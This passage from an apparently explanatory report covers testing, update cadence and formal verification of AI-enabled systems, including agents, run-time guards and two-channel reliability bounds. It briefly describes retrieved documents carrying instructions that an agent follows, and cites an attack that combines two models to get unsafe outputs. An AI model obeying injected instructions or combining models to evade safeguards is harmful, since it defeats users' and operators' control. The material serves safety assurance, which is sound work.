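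The researchers then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slowed the server. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with their best version and 26 seconds with the standard software.

Both birthplaces are correct, so a reader would hardly notice the difference, but it matters more when another program acts on the text. A company that tests its product at night on a quiet server may never see the batch sizes that occur at peak hours. Keeping the order of addition constant solves that problem and lets engineers reproduce a failure, although a wrong answer will then recur on every run.

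### Five assumptions that agents break

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers, describes five mismatches between ordinary software testing and agents. One is that ordinary testing assumes a repeated test will give the same or a predictably similar result, but an agent can take different steps from the same starting point. For example, a customer-service agent might use different refund procedures for equivalent complaints. Testers then have to decide how much variation is acceptable.

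Another assumption that can be wrong is that testing the components and a limited set of their interactions is enough to judge the system. In an invented industrial case from Mirto and colleagues, an agent works from a machine record saved before the latest firmware update. The agent makes unsafe recommendations and orders a restart that has already taken place. The saved record, the agent and the restart command could each pass their own tests.

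Testers also assume that requirements can be precise enough to check. A hospital might ask an agent to close low-risk cases and "escalate appropriately" when a case needs a doctor, but this doesn't specify which cases need one. The agent could escalate too few cases and miss patients who need help, or escalate so many that doctors stop paying attention.

The test environment causes a fourth mismatch, because testers often replace outside services with stand-ins that always behave the same way. In another of the review's invented cases, an agent drafts medical advice from kidney results that are 105 minutes old, although the limit is 60 minutes. Tests with a stand-in that always supplies fresh results would not reveal this fault.

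Ordinary testing is meant to establish correctness before release, but many later changes can make the results misleading. For example, an agent that plans rehabilitation sessions may become less reliable after a clinic changes its codes for therapy slots.

Mirto and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have long dealt with some of these problems, such as unpredictable timing in programs that run on several computers and control systems that react to their surroundings. Agents add an open-ended choice of actions, a memory that changes their later behaviour, and connections that depend on the meaning of ordinary language. Most of the review's examples are illustrations because there is little evidence about complete sequences of actions by agents in real use. Of the 262 papers, 175 used simulated environments and only 54 used real ones.

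Testers may also not know in advance what an agent will be connected to. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, extracted 240 testing practices from public documents and identified the assumptions behind them. One assumption is that the databases, tools and other systems connected to the one under test are fixed before use. But an agent partly determines its own connections while it runs. In one of the study's scenarios, an agent that maintains a picture of activity at sea chooses which ships, aircraft and other sources to ask for data. Each tool or source added to an agent's list doubles the number of combinations it could choose.

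Agents that work together add another source of failure because one agent's output, often in ordinary language, becomes another's input. In a second scenario, three agents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence gathering for the same operation. Each plan is sound on its own, but the plans rely on different positions and timetables for the same forces. The contradiction appears only when another agent combines the plans, so testing the three agents separately can't reveal it.

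The case for combinatorial testing depends on failures in agent systems usually involving only a few factors, but Richard and colleagues point out that nobody has checked whether they do. Random variation makes this hard to check. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, whom they cite, found that in seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the normal variation between runs. Distinguishing a success rate of 83% from one of 80% takes about 2,600 runs of each design. The military study ran no tests and infers most of the problems from the properties of agents. Classified programmes may have solved some of them.

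### What contracts, isolation and limits can do

An interface contract is a written statement of what data one component may send another, including units, size, permitted values and age. A useful contract also specifies what happens when data break the rules. A contract for the feature file could have banned duplicates, set a limit of 200 features, and required the system to keep using the last good file if a new one failed the check. The bad file would then probably have caused a warning instead of a three-hour outage. Cloudflare says it will now check the configuration files it generates as strictly as files from users.

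Contracts work best when the receiving program can check the rules automatically and has a safe fallback. They are much weaker at checking whether a permitted value is correct. When the utility's weather company corrected its feed by 2 °C, every new reading was within the normal range. The utility could have learned of the change only from the weather company or by comparing old and new readings for the same hours.

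Isolation means designing a system so that a fault in one component does little damage to the others. Cloudflare customers on the older proxy who didn't use bot scores had this protection by accident. The company plans more switches that can turn off a feature across its network. For learned models, Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a fixed copy of an input until engineers have checked the new version, and restricting access to a model's outputs so that nobody uses them unannounced. The fixed copy goes out of date, and someone has to maintain both versions. A bot filter needs new data quickly, so long checks would give attackers more time. Separating programs also doesn't prevent feedback through customers, prices or traffic.

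Limits on inputs and commands are useful when engineers can express the danger as a simple rule, such as the utility's fixed minimum reserve. According to Richard and colleagues, a checker placed between an agent and its tools can block forbidden actions, but a goal in ordinary language is usually too vague to enforce this way. Text that passes a format check can still be unsafe, because a document that an agent retrieves can contain instructions that the agent then follows.

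Some researchers have proposed contracts that an agent must satisfy only with a stated probability. A requirement to obey a rule in 99.9% of runs allows for variation, but under the 3/p rule a tester still needs about 3,000 runs without a violation to support the claim that an agent meets it. If ten agents each meet that standard and their violations are independent, at least one may still break a rule in about 1% of joint tasks.

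Even that calculation covers only the rules each agent must follow by itself. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, in which an attacker got unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, but less than 3% of the time from either model alone. The models weren't part of a military system, but the result is a good reason to retest the whole combination whenever someone adds or replaces an agent. Testers can also use fault injection, which means causing failures on purpose, in the messages between agents. They might change a number in a message, delay it or send it twice, then check whether any part of the system detects the error before acting.

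## How long does a test result stay valid when the system keeps changing?

A test measures one version of a system under one set of conditions, so strictly, its result applies only until something changes that could affect how often the system fails. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) say that unless their method is extended, its results hold only until the next significant software update or change in the operating environment. Further training of a model counts as a significant update, as does changing the threshold at which it raises an alarm.

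### What changes, and who can see it

Suppose the hypothetical utility that sets its reserve by forecast adds a language model hosted by an outside supplier. The model reads outage reports and suggests adjustments to the reserve. At least six things in this system can change after a test.

| What changes | Who changes it | Can the utility see it? |
|---|---|---|
| The forecasting model, through retraining | The utility's own data team | Yes, if it stores the version with every forecast |
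| The hosted language model | The supplier | Only if the supplier announces it or the utility tests for it |
| Prompts and tools | The utility's engineers, or the owner of an outside tool | Its own edits, yes; changes inside an outside tool, often not |
| Data feeds | Weather and metering companies | A new format, usually; a new meaning behind the same format, rarely |
| Surrounding code | The utility's engineers and software suppliers | Its own changes, yes, though there may be too many to read |
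| The world | Customers, the weather, the economy | Only through later data |

Buyers don't always ask for information about changes to an AI system. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed a hypothetical AI project and a conventional one through the planning documents for the US military's main route for buying software. The core guidance gave weak or no direction on when to retrain a model, how to trace its versions or how to handle drift. Supplementary documents filled some of the gaps.

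### The pace of change

Between September 2025 and February 2026, the AI company Anthropic released three leading models, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, or about one every two and a half months. Industrial control equipment often stays in service for 15 years or more, long enough for about 70 model releases at that pace.

Slower updates also add up when a system has many parts. If each of twelve components changes once a quarter, the whole system changes about every eight days.

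AI tools also speed up changes to ordinary code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the median request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. By then the company labelled about 90% of requests as AI-written. AI may not explain the whole increase. The study's main estimate, which compared developers with others at the company in the same months, was a 1.46-fold gain, and developers chose when to start using the tools, which may have skewed that estimate.

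Human review didn't keep up with the number of requests, which grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. The share of requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total also grew, the number of requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, to roughly the company's entire output before the goal was announced.

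Evidence from elsewhere is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code took 11.8% more rounds of review. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written requests took about the same number of rounds but about 20% longer to get from first human review to approval.

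It is also unclear whether faster change has made software less stable. At the company, the share of requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written request with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out a slower decline, since these measures miss many defects and outages. Of the earlier studies they cite, one found that a coding tool increased speed but reduced quality, and another found that people rewrite agents' code more often. A controlled experiment found that code written with AI help was no harder for later developers to maintain.

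As changes to a host system become more frequent, it will have more bad changes each month, even if the share of bad ones stays the same. If 1 change in 100 causes a fault, tripling the number of changes triples the number of faults.

### Testing a system that changes every week

Suppose a company runs 2,000 trials a day and wants to show that its system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. By the 3/p rule, it needs 30,000 trials without a failure, which takes 15 days. If it updates the system every week and counts only the trials of the current version, each version gets 14,000. They support a limit of only about 1 in 4,700. With r trials a day and T days between updates, the lowest failure rate the company can support is

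p = 3 / (rT)

Daily updates would raise the limit to about 1 in 670, and quarterly updates would lower it to about 1 in 61,000. The company could also keep its weekly updates and run 4,300 trials a day.

If the company runs the trials in service, it can't claim 1 in 4,700 until the seventh day, when it replaces the version. If it runs them before release, users get a tested version, but every repair reaches them a week late.

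Combining the trials from successive versions gives a limit on their average failure rate. A year of weekly updates gives 728,000 trials, and if none of them fails, they support an average limit of 1 failure in 243,000 uses across the 52 versions. If 51 versions were perfect and one failed once in 4,700 uses, the average would still be within that limit. The combined record is evidence about how well the company usually builds its updates, but the current version could be an exception.

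### What can carry over from the old version

The easiest evidence to get about a new version comes from regression tests, which are stored tests that engineers rerun after each change. They are good at showing that an old fault has come back. They are less useful for estimating the failure rate, because engineers usually add a test when something goes wrong, so the collection doesn't match the operational profile. If engineers keep adjusting a model until it passes the same tests, those tests also become a poor guide to how it will handle new inputs.

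An updated model can make fewer mistakes overall and still make new ones. Suppose the clinic's old door model got 30 of 10,000 stored pictures wrong, and the retrained one gets 25 wrong. If the old model got 15 of those 25 right, the update has fixed 20 mistakes and added 15. If all 15 come from one clinic, that clinic has a worse alarm. Engineers therefore need to compare the two models picture by picture.

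Engineers can also analyse which parts of a system a change could affect, then repeat only the tests of those parts. This works well for ordinary code with clear boundaries. If an engineer changes the colour of the fridge alarm's display, and the display code can't alter the temperature or the timer, the earlier tests of the alarm rule are still valid. But retraining a neural network can change all its parameters, so engineers can't easily say which of its answers will stay the same.

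Changing one component can also make the tests of an unchanged component out of date. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) showed this in a driving simulator. A neural network drove the car, and a run-time guard braked when laser measurements showed that a crash was close. Versions of the network from five stages of training each drove the same 2,400 trips, with and without the guard.

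With twice the usual number of vehicles on the road and the guard off, one later version of the network crashed 26% less often than an earlier one (0.51 times per kilometre, compared with 0.69). With the guard on, the later version crashed 18% more often, because the guard prevented only 60% of its crashes, compared with 75% of the earlier version's. The later version had learned to avoid many of the situations that the guard could handle, and a larger share of those that remained were too hard for the guard.

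In Terrosi and colleagues' simulated-car experiment, the network changed but the guard did not. An engineer who reused the guard's old success rate would have underestimated the crash rate with the later version of the network by 39% across all traffic levels. The simulated car was far worse than any real product, crashing every five or six kilometres even with the guard. The researchers say the experiment shows that such an error can happen, but not how often it does. They conclude that engineers need to test the network and guard together after every change to the network.

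Repairs also raise the question of how much more testing a program needs. Engineers commonly require that safety-critical software contain no known faults, so when it fails during testing, they must find the fault and remove it, as Littlewood and Wright (1997) explain in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*. Littlewood's approach of treating the repaired program as new is less strict than it sounds. It gives no credit for earlier successes, but it also ignores the failure, which is a reason to have less confidence in the program and perhaps in the team that wrote it.

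In Salako and Zhao's example, an assessor believes there is a 75% chance that a program's failure rate is 1 in 100,000 uses and a 25% chance that it is just over 1 in 10,000. An assessor with these beliefs would need about 20,500 clean tests. If the program fails on test 10,000, her confidence that it has the lower failure rate drops to about 42%. Unless the repair gives her another reason to change her mind, she now needs about 36,000 clean tests. A convincing explanation of the fault would reduce that number, and a sign that the same mistake occurs elsewhere in the code would increase it.

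### When a change is probably an improvement

Assessors can claim more for a new version if they have good reason to think it is safer than the old one. In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) used conservative Bayesian inference to work out how much more. Their strongest result requires "unconditional improvement", which means the assessor is confident, with some probability φ, that the new version's failure rate is no higher than the old version's, whatever the old version's true rate is.

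Adding an independent safety device can meet this condition. If the device can prevent accidents but not cause them, the new version fails only on inputs where the old one also failed. The assessor's remaining doubt is whether the design or her analysis contains errors.

Let p be the failure rate that the new version has to beat, and let ε be a lower rate that the assessor already thinks each version probably meets. If the old version has a very long record without failures, and the new one passes n tests, the worst-case odds that the new version is good enough are

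φ/(1 − φ) × ((1 − ε)/(1 − p))ⁿ

Suppose the same assessor, with ε at 1 in 100,000 and p at 1 in 10,000, starts out 90% confident in the improvement. Her odds then rise from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, or 95% confidence, after about 8,300 clean tests instead of 20,500. At 2,000 tests a day, this takes just over four days instead of ten, which is short enough to finish between weekly updates.

The wording of the condition matters. An assessor might know only that products built with a newer method are usually at least as safe as those built with an older one. That also gives her 90% confidence that the new version is no worse, but only on average across the old version's possible failure rates, not at each one. The 10% of cases in which the new version is worse could all be cases in which the old one was excellent. A very long clean record is strong evidence that the old version was excellent, so it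 makes those cases more likely. In one example, confidence in the new version rose until the old one had handled about 500 million demands without a failure, then started to fall.

A weekly retrained model rarely meets the stronger condition. Engineers may retrain it to make it faster or more accurate on average, which doesn't guarantee fewer dangerous failures. The formula also assumes one change after a very long clean record, whereas each weekly version has a short record and many predecessors. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues describe their result as a first step towards handling repeated changes.

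The method can also be used when the system stays the same but its surroundings change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that has operated through the winter and will now operate in summer in the same city. Difficult conditions make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so they assume 90% confidence that the car will fail no more often in summer. On that assumption, 1,000 winter driving scenarios without a failure count as about 120 summer ones. A company that tested in summer couldn't use the same argument to support operating in winter.

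### Detecting a change that nobody announced

A supplier can change a hosted model without changing its name or address. The supplier might retrain the model, store its parameters with fewer digits to save memory, or edit the hidden instructions that come before every prompt. Customers can try to detect such changes by regularly sending the same prompts and comparing the answers.

One different answer is weak evidence that the model has changed, because an unchanged model can answer the same prompt in many ways, so the customer has to compare how often each kind of answer occurs. In the Thinking Machines Lab experiment, 8 answers out of 1,000 gave Feynman's birthplace as "New York City". If 40 out of 1,000 did so a month later, the difference would be very unlikely to be random, since random variation produces one that large less than once in 100,000 comparisons.

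A permutation test applies this idea to whole answers. The customer collects a set of old answers and a set of new ones, then calculates how different the two sets are. A program pools the answers, splits them at random into two sets and recalculates the difference, repeating this thousands of times. If only 1 random split in 1,000 gives a difference as large as the original difference, the old and new answers probably came from different systems.

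A change in the answers may have a cause other than a new model. If a customer collected the old answers at night and the new ones at noon, the difference might only reflect a busier server, so both sets should cover the same times of day. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A daily test with a 1% false alarm rate will give about three or four a year.

Detecting that a model has changed is easier than detecting that it has become worse. A new model may phrase nearly everything differently, which a few hundred answers can reveal. If its accuracy has dropped from 95% to 93%, a customer needs about 2,200 answers from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. A customer who detects a change therefore has good reason to repeat the regression tests. Detecting no change is weaker evidence that the model has stayed the same, because a change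 may affect only questions that the customer didn't ask.

### Keeping one version in place

A company can avoid much of this work by staying on one version. If that version runs for a year at 2,000 uses a day without a failure, the company can put an upper limit of about 1 in 243,000 on the failure rate of the version still in service. Some suppliers let customers choose a fixed version of a hosted model. A company can also run a model on its own machines if the supplier makes the parameters available.

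A frozen version of a model keeps its faults, including any security holes that attackers discover later. The world also changes, so a forecasting model built before a city's drivers bought electric cars will become less accurate even if the model stays the same. The data feeds and surrounding code can still change too.

Companies that update often also remove faults quickly, which is a good reply to the argument from testing. Suppose 2% of updates add a fault that causes two failures a day until the next update. With weekly updates, the company gets about one such fault a year, and it causes 14 failures. With quarterly updates, it gets one about every 12 years, but each causes around 180 failures. Both schedules average about 15 failures a year. The weekly schedule probably does better in practice, because a quarterly update contains more changes and so is more likely to include a bad one.

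This reply is strongest when failures are easy to notice and people can recover from them. If a single failure could black out a city, the company should care more about how often it installs a faulty version than about how quickly it removes one. Fast updates also do little about faults that haven't caused a failure yet, because nobody knows they need fixing. At 2,000 uses a day, a fault that causes one failure in a million uses will cause one about every 500 days.

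A sensible compromise for an essential service is to make urgent repairs quickly and change the model rarely. The company can keep each repair small enough for engineers to analyse what it affects. It can also agree with a regulator in advance which changes need no new approval, as makers of some medical devices do.

The supplier of a hosted model may still set a date after which the old version stops working. If the replacement must pass 30,000 trials without a failure, and the company using it can run 2,000 a day, testing has to start at least 15 days before that date. The company should allow much longer, because a system that fails on average once in 30,000 uses has only about a 37% chance of passing all 30,000 trials on the first attempt.

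## Can mathematical proof do what testing cannot?

Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs somebody tries, a proof can cover every input in a range, including rare ones that a tester might wait years to see. Engineers call this formal verification and have used it on ordinary software for decades. In a system with an AI component, they can try to prove properties of the learned model, the code around it, or a run-time guard that limits what the model can do. Proofs about the model are the hardest to get, and they often don't cover the properties people most want to know about.

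### Bounding a network's output by hand

Suppose the clinic replaces its fridge alarm with a tiny neural network. The input x is the number of degrees above or below 5 °C. The network has two neurons, each of which outputs zero if the number it receives is negative and otherwise passes that number on:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

The network adds h₁ and h₂ to get a score, y, and the alarm sounds if y is above 4. The clinic wants a proof that the alarm never sounds between 2 °C and 8 °C, which means for any x from −3 to 3.

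The simplest method is to follow the range of possible values through the network. Each of the two neurons outputs a value between 0 and 3, so the method puts the score between 0 and 6. Since 6 is above the limit of 4, this doesn't prove that the network stays within the limit. It does stay within it, because the two neurons are never active together, but the calculation allowed both to output 3 at once.

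A verifier, the program that searches for the proof, can fix this by splitting the range at x = 0. If x is zero or more, h₂ is zero and the score is at most 3. If x is negative, h₁ is zero and the score is again at most 3. The two cases cover every temperature in the range, however finely it is measured.

Splitting quickly becomes expensive, because each extra neuron can double the number of cases. A network with 300 neurons could need 2³⁰⁰ of them, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers therefore start with straight lines. Between −3 and 3, h₁ is never above the line (x + 3)/2, and h₂ is never above (3 − x)/2. Adding the lines gives

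y ≤ (x + 3)/2 + (3 − x)/2 = 3

The x cancels out, so the verifier gets the right limit without splitting any cases. In larger networks the lines give a looser limit than the true one, and the verifier splits the cases that seem to cause most of the gap. It ends with a proof, a counterexample (an input that breaks the rule), or a timeout, which is not evidence that the network is unsafe.

### From 300 neurons to 138 million parameters

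The best-known early result came in 2017, when Katz, Barrett and colleagues applied a verifier called Reluplex to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft that used 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Each network took five inputs describing the situation in the air and scored five possible turn advisories. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of its 186 ACAS Xu problems.

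The competition had 3,618 problems on 553 networks. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. In the problems for this network, tools had to determine whether small changes to a single pixel, or to as many as all 150,528 input values, could change the label. A problem's inclusion doesn't mean that any tool solved it. A benchmark devoted to transformers, the design behind most language models, used two networks with at most 76,000 parameters, while large language models have billions. The benchmark's designers had deliberately kept its networks shallow and narrow.

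Some of the properties were close to what a utility might want. For one group of networks, which predicted how to run a power grid, the tools had to show that if demand differed slightly from a known case, the predictions would not break the limits on lines, voltages and generators by more than a set tolerance. Another group estimated the remaining life of aircraft parts, and in some of its problems the tools had to check whether the estimate always moved in the right direction when a reading changed.

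For images, proofs often cover only tiny changes to the input. One benchmark allowed an indoor robot's camera to move by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Another used networks trained specifically to be easy to verify. One of these labelled 83.5% of 10,000 small test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the 10,000, a leading verifier could prove that the label would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. A wider network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but the verifier could prove this for only 60.3% of the pictures, probably because it reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per picture on 14% of them.

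Each proof covers one picture and very small changes to it, so the 66.0% is still a test result, measured on 10,000 pictures. It applies to new pictures only if they resemble those 10,000.

The network that a tool analyses can also differ from the one that runs. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. An input very close to the limit can therefore pass on one machine and fail on another. Rounding is also why a language model on a busy server can give different answers to the same prompt.

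### Why a proved model is not a proved system

Engineers can't prove that a vision model is correct because it has no precise specification. *Formal methods + AI*, a post by Galois, a company that specialises in proving software correct, gives the example of a network that must not mistake a stop sign for a tree. Engineers can't define a stop sign in pixel values, so they prove that pictures almost identical to a known one get the same label, which doesn't cover a sign that the car sees from a new angle.

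Even when a specification exists, it can be wrong. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in February 2005 because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the system used whichever it judged healthier. That computer gave the right commands but couldn't send them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both computers had failed. The mistake was in the requirements for judging a computer's health, so a proof that the software met those requirements would not have found it.

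The proof doesn't cover sensors or people either. If the clinic's thermometer sticks at 5 °C, x is always zero and the alarm never sounds, so the vaccines can spoil even though the theorem about the network is still true. A nurse might also switch the alarm off because it woke a patient.

Engineers can extend a proof beyond the network itself by adding a model of the world, but the proof then depends on that model being right. One of the competition's benchmarks concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. No verifier can check every possible image, so researchers attached a second network that generates an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent surrounding conditions. The verifier then has only four inputs to consider, but the result applies only to images that the second network can generate. If that network cannot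 generate glare on wet tarmac, for example, the proof does not cover those conditions.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that information can change or disappear at each step from sensor to model to plan to physical action. They conclude that a proved property of a model provides practical assurance only when engineers connect it to the requirements of the whole system.

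### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that, given the world model, the system meets the specification. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a claim that harm is impossible.

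Mathematical proof is attractive because engineers might not have to understand the AI that does the work. If a huge model designs a small controller for a power station, the proof only has to cover the controller. The model could even write the proof, because a checking program would reject an invalid one.

Critics have focused on the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody can describe things like human biology accurately enough for a proof to give strong guarantees about them. This objection is strong for tasks that involve bodies, persuasion or politics, but weaker for a power grid or a reactor, where engineers already rely on approximate physical models with safety margins. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues,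 2023) concluded that existing methods could not deliver provable guarantees for systems with learned components. It recommended aiming for statistical guarantees, with assumptions that engineers can trace from the component to the whole system.

In 2026 much of this work is still at the planning stage. In a research agenda published in October, Zheng and 13 colleagues argue that applying formal verification directly to large general-purpose models raises severe problems of scale and specification. They propose using such models to help build explicit descriptions of objects, positions and rules, then concentrating the proofs on parts that engineers can specify. They list how accurately those descriptions match the physical world as an unsolved problem.

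A few systems already have a similar division of labour. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe their company's engineering software, in which learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks them against hard physical limits, and a trusted simulation or algorithm decides. The company reports that the share of airflow simulations on new aircraft shapes that reached a stable solution rose from under 1% to 74% over 100 cases. But it still describes parts of its reactor-control application as research targets.

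### Proving the code around the model

Proofs about ordinary code are much more practical, partly because they can treat the model as an unknown. Suppose the utility that sets its reserve by forecast has code that calculates the reserve as the high forecast minus the central one, with a minimum of 200 MW. An engineer can prove that the reserve is at least 200 MW for any two numbers the model supplies, so the proof still holds after the model is retrained.

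The phrase "any two numbers" excludes "not a number", a special value that computers use for the result of an invalid calculation. Checking whether this value is less than any other always returns false. If the model outputs it as the reserve, the check for a reserve below 200 MW returns false and the code passes the value on unchanged. A proof that assumed real numbers would miss this fault.

Until recently, such proofs took too much skilled labour for most software. The team that verified seL4, a small operating-system core, reported in 2009 that it had spent about 20 person-years on roughly 8,700 lines of code. Language models can now draft many proofs, and they can try repeatedly because a checker rejects any proof with a faulty step. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them.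 The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in one programming language designed for proofs, 44% in another and 27% in a third. Newer models probably do better, but most of these problems were small and self-contained, unlike a grid operator's software.

AI has also made verification tools quicker to build. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build a network verifier called vibecheck in two months. It came second among the 13 tools in the 2026 competition. The result is impressive but calls for care, because a false proof can go unnoticed. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but if a tool wrongly reports a proof, the organisers may not find out unless another tool finds a counterexample. They deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and give 10 for a right one, and two of the benchmarks exist to catch faulty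 verifiers.

Even if proofs become easier to produce, the specification can still be wrong. If it only requires a reserve above 200 MW, a program can meet it by running every power station all day. The easiest property to specify is that a program never crashes, and trying to prove that could have exposed the fault in Cloudflare's newer proxy before the long feature file reached it. It wouldn't have caught the failure in the older proxy, which kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so some customers' sites blocked real people. Zheng and colleagues suggest using AI to draft specifications from documents and to find missing assumptions, but they want independent checks on the results. If the same model writes the code and the specification, it can make the same mistake in both.

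### A guard with a checked fallback

The most practical part to verify is often a guard that limits the model from outside. The standard version is the Simplex design, which Lui Sha described in 2001. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when the system nears the edge of the region where the simpler one can keep it safe.

Suppose an AI component is driving a delivery cart towards a wall, and the fallback is to brake. A cart that is moving at speed v and decelerates at b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. The safe region is every combination of speed and distance to the wall where the distance is at least v²/(2b).

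The guard can't wait until the cart reaches the edge of this region, because the AI may accelerate before the next check. If checks are t seconds apart and the cart can accelerate by at most a, the guard leaves the AI in control only if

d − (vt + at²/2) ≥ (v + at)²/(2b)

where d is the distance to the wall. The left side is the room left after one more interval at full acceleration, and the right side is the room needed to stop from the new speed. At 10 metres per second, with acceleration of 2, braking of 4 and a check every tenth of a second, the guard has to brake when the wall is about 14 metres away.

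The proof is short. If the condition holds at one check, the cart will still have room to stop at the next, whatever the AI does in between. At that next check, either the condition holds again or the brakes take over in time. So a cart that starts in the safe region never hits the wall. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI works, so the company can retrain it every week without repeating the proof.

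The proof does depend on the brakes. If a wet floor cuts the braking from 4 to 2 metres per second squared, a cart that was just inside the limit can hit the wall at about 7 metres per second. The designer could assume the floor is always wet, but then the guard would have to brake 27 metres from the wall, and the cart would be slow even when the floor is dry. The proof also assumes that the wall is the only obstacle. If a worker steps out five metres ahead, the cart is immediately outside the safe region, and no switching rule can return it there.

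No one had proved that the guard in Terrosi and colleagues' simulated car could always stop the car in time, which is why retraining the network could make the guard less effective. Even a proved guard has this problem to some extent, because a retrained model might choose wet floors more often.

### Combining a tested model with a proved guard

Engineers can't normally multiply the failure rates of two programs, but Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplication is valid. Their result grew out of Littlewood's work on the protection system at Sizewell B, which has a complex software channel and a simple hardwired one.

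Let pA be the probability that the complex channel fails when the system needs it. Let pB be the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one situation in which it would fail. Then

probability that the system fails ≤ pA × pB

The system fails only if both channels fail together, and the simple one can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. The system's failure probability is then at most the probability that the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Perfection is a property of the simple channel as a whole, so it doesn't depend on whether a given input is difficult. If we know how likely the complex channel is to fail and how likely the simple one is to be imperfect, learning that the simple one is imperfect gives no further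 information about whether the complex one will fail on that input, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

The bound requires that either channel can make the system safe by itself, and that the simple one is simple enough for perfection to be believable. The channels also have to share very little. Littlewood and Rushby allow for shared faults, such as a mistake in the requirements, by adding a probability C that both channels fail together:

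probability that the system fails ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

In one example, C is 1 in 100,000, the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands, and the simple one has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect. Multiplying the two channel figures and adding C gives about 2 in 100,000. If both channels improve to 1 in 10,000, their product falls to 1 in 100 million, but the total is still just over 1 in 100,000 because of C. Beyond a certain point, improving either channel barely lowers the total unless engineers also reduce what the two have in common.

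For an AI component, the formula can greatly reduce the testing needed. Supporting a claim of 1 failure in 100,000 demands by testing alone takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. With a guard that has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, roughly 3,000 trials of the model would be enough, leaving shared faults aside. The learned model has to be the complex channel. Bensalem and colleagues consider it unlikely that a learned model for a real-world task could be perfect, since failures are so easy to find. A guard that is known to fail sometimes, like the one in the simulated car, does not reduce the testing needed under this formula, because pB is then 1. A later paper, *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, studies channels that are only "quasi-perfect".

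The weak point is the estimate of pB, the probability that the supposedly perfect channel is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience of assessing it, and they suggest values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. A formal proof is good evidence, but proofs can be wrong. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood give the example of a 1994 analysis of whether messages on a car's internal network would always arrive on time. Researchers had "proven" the analysis correct, and manufacturers used it for at least 20 million cars before others found a flaw in 2007. Burns and Littlewood believe that the flaw would not have caused any missed deadlines. They add that a supposedly perfect channel might also fail because of wrong hardware data, bugs in the tools or engineers who misapply the tools. For a simple, well-tested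 timing channel, they would still accept a probability of imperfection below 1 in 1,000.

### When there is no safe way to stop

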